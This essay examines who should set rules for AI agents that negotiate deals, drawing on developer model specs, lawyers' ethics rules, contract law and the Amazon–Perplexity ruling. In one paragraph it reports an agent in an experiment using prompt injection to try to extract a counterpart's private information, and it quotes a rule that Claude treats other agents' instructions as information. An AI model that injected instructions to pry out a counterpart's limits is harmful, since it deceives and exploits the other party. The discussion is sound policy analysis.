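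## Who should set the rules that negotiating agents follow?

The platform may not be the best party to set the rules if a large hirer can pay it to adopt a ranking that suits the hirer. The alternatives also have weaknesses.

| Rule-setter | Main tools | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and written guidance | Its model may act for both sides, and users have little say |
| Market operator | Entry conditions, rankings, penalties | It may be the seller, or depend on a few big customers |
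| Lawmaker | Statutes, regulators, courts | It acts slowly and sees few of the deals |
| Principal | Instructions and spending limits | It has little reason to protect the other side or outsiders |

Four sources of rules can affect the same deal. When a shopper's agent buys from Walmart, a developer has trained the agent, Walmart has set the conditions for access, the shopper has given instructions, and contract law determines who owes what. The dispute is over who should decide how the agent bargains and how much it gives up.

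### What Anthropic is asking law firms

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about negotiating agents. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, the company wants to learn how lawyers protect a client's interests while keeping the result fair. It is also working on "negotiating norms" for models that deal with each other. Anthropic declined to comment, and these details come from unnamed sources.

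Anthropic is weighing how far an agent should distrust its counterpart, with the aim of keeping it sceptical but not paranoid. In one of the negotiations that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, an agent tried to extract private information through prompt injection, which means slipping an instruction into a message in the hope that the other agent will obey it. An agent negotiating for someone hiring a van might reveal its top price if it trusted every message, but if it trusted nothing, it would also ignore genuine booking data showing that vans were scarce and might lose a deal that suited both sides.

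Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check back with its user. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, users who took part throughout earned more, but their agents also misled them more often. A user also can't approve every step of 2,000 simultaneous negotiations.

A signed mandate might reduce the need for check-ins. Anthropic has explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander (2026) compares this document to a power of attorney in *AI ska förhandla din lön*. For example, a hirer could authorise any price up to $85 and require the agent to ask before paying more or accepting an unfamiliar term.

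### What developers ask of their models now

Anthropic already has a written rule on how its model, Claude, should treat people it does not represent. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the businesses that deploy the model and their users. The other party to a negotiation is not a principal, and Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards that party without representing its interests.

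On a plain reading, the rule lets an owner's agent running Claude ask $95 for the van without mentioning a cheaper one nearby, but not invent a rival hirer who had offered $95. It is harder to say what consideration requires. Perhaps the agent should question an offer of $950 that is obviously a mistake, but the rule doesn't oblige it to settle for $80.

Anthropic asks Claude to be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and lets it treat hostile ones with suspicion. Claude should treat instructions from other agents as information, not as commands. So it doesn't have to obey a message ordering it to reveal its negotiating limit, though a persuasive argument might still change its mind.

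The ranking of principals matters when a marketplace supplies the agents, because the marketplace is then the operator and Anthropic usually gives operators more trust than users. A hirer who accepts a free agent from a van-hire platform may get one that follows the platform's instructions first, though users keep some protections that the platform can't remove.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as considering the situation of the people a model's work affects, following the social and professional norms that apply, and producing work that people can depend on. That leaves open whose norms apply, since a car dealer and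 a family lawyer have quite different ideas about bluffing.

The revision also lets users explicitly override a rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which used to be a root-level rule, the highest kind (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference. He also notes a new rule that the model must not get around a prohibition by delegating, so an agent that may not lie to a supplier may not have another agent do it instead.

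OpenAI is wary of going much further than this. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it says, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". By that reasoning, an agent should normally bargain hard for a landlord who wants it to, within the Spec's limits. Anthropic's rule leads to much the same result, because Claude does not represent the tenant.

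Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). Anthropic warns on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may fall short of it.

### How far the comparison with lawyers goes

Lawyers are an obvious model because they are supposed to be loyal to one side and honest with both. In the United States, most states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. These cover three matters that bear on negotiating agents:

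- **Zeal.** A lawyer should be committed to the client's interests, but need not "press for every advantage". The client decides whether to settle.
- **Honesty.** A lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help it.
- **Puffery.** Statements about what something is worth, or what a client would accept, ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact.

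So a lawyer whose client would rent out the van for $60 may say the client won't go below $90, but may not claim that somebody else has offered $90. The Bar Association justifies the exception by pointing to "generally accepted conventions in negotiation". Bluffs about limits do little harm if everyone expects and discounts them.

AI agents may not share that convention. When Pan and colleagues' agents described a preference as a fixed limit, they were bluffing in a way that the rules generally allow lawyers to. But an agent that took such a bluff literally might reject a good deal. An agent whose developer forbade bluffing would be at a disadvantage against agents that bluffed freely.

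A ban on bluffing that covered everyone would also affect prices. Suppose an owner's agent asks each hirer's agent whether it could pay $95. Under the ban, only agents with lower limits can say no, so an agent that declines to answer reveals that it could pay. To keep limits private, every agent would always have to decline such questions, even when a truthful no would have helped its principal.

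The comparison is weakest when the same developer's model represents both sides. The Model Rules forbid a lawyer from representing two parties whose interests in a negotiation are fundamentally antagonistic, and they generally treat one lawyer's conflict of interest as the whole firm's. If hirers and owners meet at random, a model that half of each group uses will be on both sides of a quarter of all deals. At a 70% share, it will be on both sides of about half.

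That rule exists partly to protect confidentiality, which software may do better than a law firm. Two partners in a firm might talk over lunch, but two copies of Claude in separate conversations can't see each other's instructions unless somebody connects them.

Divided loyalty is more worrying. A copy of a model collects no fees, but its developer earns far more from a big retailer than from someone who hires a van twice a year. The developer could train the model in ways that suited the retailer, perhaps without intending to. None of the bargaining experiments tested for this. Informed consent, which lets law firms handle some conflicts, would not help much if only a few developers made good agents, because customers who objected might have nobody else to hire.

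An opponent can also practise against a copy of the agent. A van owner who knows which model hirers use can rent the same model and negotiate with it thousands of times to learn what makes it concede. A lawyer can't practise against a copy of opposing counsel. Hirers could practise too, but someone who needs a van twice a year has little reason to.

Bar authorities can take away a lawyer's licence, but a model has no career to lose, so any penalty must fall on the company that trained or deployed it. In their report on Project Swap, Anthropic's researchers suggest borrowing from other professions. US stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Colliander reports the researchers' view that agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether they understand their clients. Project Swap's agents judged their users' taste in books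 only somewhat better than chance, so some would probably have struggled with such a test.

### When an agent's deal binds its principal

US law already lets software make contracts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. The drafters compared the programs to tools and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the result. Under a federal law from 2000, courts may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because software made it, as long as the software's actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

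*Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* points out that that attribution could be quite uncertain. The agents in Project Deal worked from a general mandate given in a short interview, and users did not approve particular purchases. The agent that bought its user a snowboard he already owned arguably went beyond its mandate.

Suppose a hirer sets a limit of $100 and its agent agrees to pay the owner $105. If a court treats the agent as a tool, the hirer probably owes $105 and can only try to recover the extra $5 from whoever supplied the software. If the court borrows from the law on human agents, the deal binds the hirer only if the hirer gave the owner good reason to think the agent was allowed to pay that much. Showing the owner a signed mandate that states the limit would protect the hirer, but the owner would then know to ask for $100. A neutral third party could hold the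 mandate instead and, once the agents had agreed on a price, confirm whether it was within the limit.

Mistakes raise a different problem. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, programs had traded two cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The trading platform reversed the trades, and the court ruled against the platform. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew. That approach would be hard to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its prices or a formula for them.

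Even when a deal clearly binds both sides, they may disagree about its terms. Online shops usually rely on terms that a person clicks to accept, which suits agents poorly. AAA's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* describes a proposed remedy, the Legal Context Protocol, from the American Arbitration Association and the blockchain company Integra Ledger. It works as follows:

1. The seller puts its legal terms at a known location where agents can find them.
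2. The agents verify the terms before they deal.
3. The system stores a hash of the terms with the payment. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one word of the text would produce a different code.

If the van comes back late and the two firms disagree about the fee, they can check which text they agreed to. The protocol is free to use, although the AAA earns money from resolving disputes. The AAA acknowledges that the protocol does not fix model errors or settle whether an agent had authority. The protocol might also spread conventions. If most firms adopt the same basic terms because their agents can read them, whoever drafts those terms will decide who normally pays for a late return.

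### May a seller turn a buyer's agent away?

A hirer's agent can't do much if owners refuse to deal with it. The leading US case concerns the AI company Perplexity's browser, Comet, which has a tool that shops on Amazon for its users. PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026) reports that a court temporarily barred the tool from Amazon in March 2026.

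The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that ban on 4 August. It found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)).

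Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the August ruling, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left that ruling in place on 10 September. The underlying lawsuit continued after the August decision, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

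The ruling concerned only a temporary ban, so it gives limited support to Rijo's conclusion that no statute now lets retailers bar agents. Amazon could still win the lawsuit, and lifting an order against Perplexity does not require Amazon to serve Perplexity's users on equal terms.

In an interview for *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026), Zach Shefska, who runs the car-buying service CarEdge, argues that people already send estate agents and lawyers to negotiate for them, and that a dealer that gives human shoppers a written price should need a compelling reason to withhold it from an authorised AI agent. He accepts that dealers may check who an agent works for, and he wouldn't force every business to negotiate with every agent. His company sells negotiating agents to car buyers, so it would benefit from such a rule. Dealers could get around the rule by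 no longer giving anyone a written price.

Sellers can reasonably object to the cost of producing so many quotes. In the earlier example of van quotes between $60 and $100, gathering 100 quotes instead of nine would save the hirer only about $3.60 on average. If each quote costs an owner 10 cents to produce, the extra 91 cost the owners $9.10 in total, nearly all of it for hires they won't get. A fee of 10 cents per quote would discourage excessive requests without shutting agents out.

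Access rules also affect what sellers learn about buyers. Meta and the software company Sierra have announced a Personal Agent Protocol that would let businesses recognise authorised agents. If recognition also reveals which model a buyer uses, sellers can charge users of weak models more. A protocol could confirm an agent's authority without naming its model, though an experienced seller might still recognise the model by its style.

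### Who decides how much an agent concedes?

The best argument for letting developers build in restraint is that principals can't easily create it on their own. In the earlier van-hire example, agents that insisted on $30 of the $40 surplus spread until every firm earned less than under an even split, yet no firm could gain by going back alone. A developer whose model ran most of the agents could change all of those agents in one update. The same reasoning applies to dirty tricks such as prompt injection. If prompt injection is profitable, every firm has to spend money on using it and defending against it. Lawyers risk less by being honest because opposing counsel must be honest too.

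The opposing argument is that restraint moves money from one side of a deal to the other, and the people deciding how much would answer to almost none of those affected. Suppose a developer's model negotiates a million van hires a year and a change in training lowers the average price by $1. Owners lose $1 million a year and hirers gain it. Neither group had a say, and judging by the satisfaction scores in Project Deal, they might not notice. Rich firms could also escape the restraint most easily. A large owner could train its own hard-bargaining agent and take $30 from every hirer whose default agent gives way.

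Developers could try to close that escape route by agreeing on how hard their agents may bargain. But they are competitors, and agreements between competitors that affect prices are the kind that competition law exists to prevent.

Lawyers' rules suggest a compromise, because they restrict how a lawyer bargains but let the client decide what to accept. Developers and lawmakers could ban lies, threats and prompt injection by agents, but let users decide what to concede. There is a strong case for these rules, since they prevent waste without taking a legitimate advantage from any honest user. They would still affect prices somewhat, as the $95 question shows.

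However, the compromise doesn't cover the many principals who will give no instructions about concessions, so somebody has to choose a default for their agents. Agents that give way by default would help whoever bargained hardest, while agents that bargain hard by default could start the race that restraint was meant to prevent.

In Project Swap, half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and half had instructions to see that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that ruthlessness improved an agent's result by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus improved it six times as much. If that held elsewhere, rules about tone would matter less than access to good models. But this was a friendly market for free books, and the agents might have done much worse if all of them had been ruthless.

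Defaults could also cover when to refuse an offer. Hard agents do well only because others accept $10. If other agents offered an even split and refused anything worse, a hard agent would close no deals with them, while two fair agents would still gain $20 each. So a developer that trains its agents to be generous should probably also train them to refuse bad offers. Neither side knows the other's limit, so the agents would have to estimate an even split from market prices. While hard agents were common, each refusal would also cost a fair agent the $10 it could have accepted. A hirer who must have a van on Saturday may not be able to risk refusing, and would gain more from a rule that restrained the owner.
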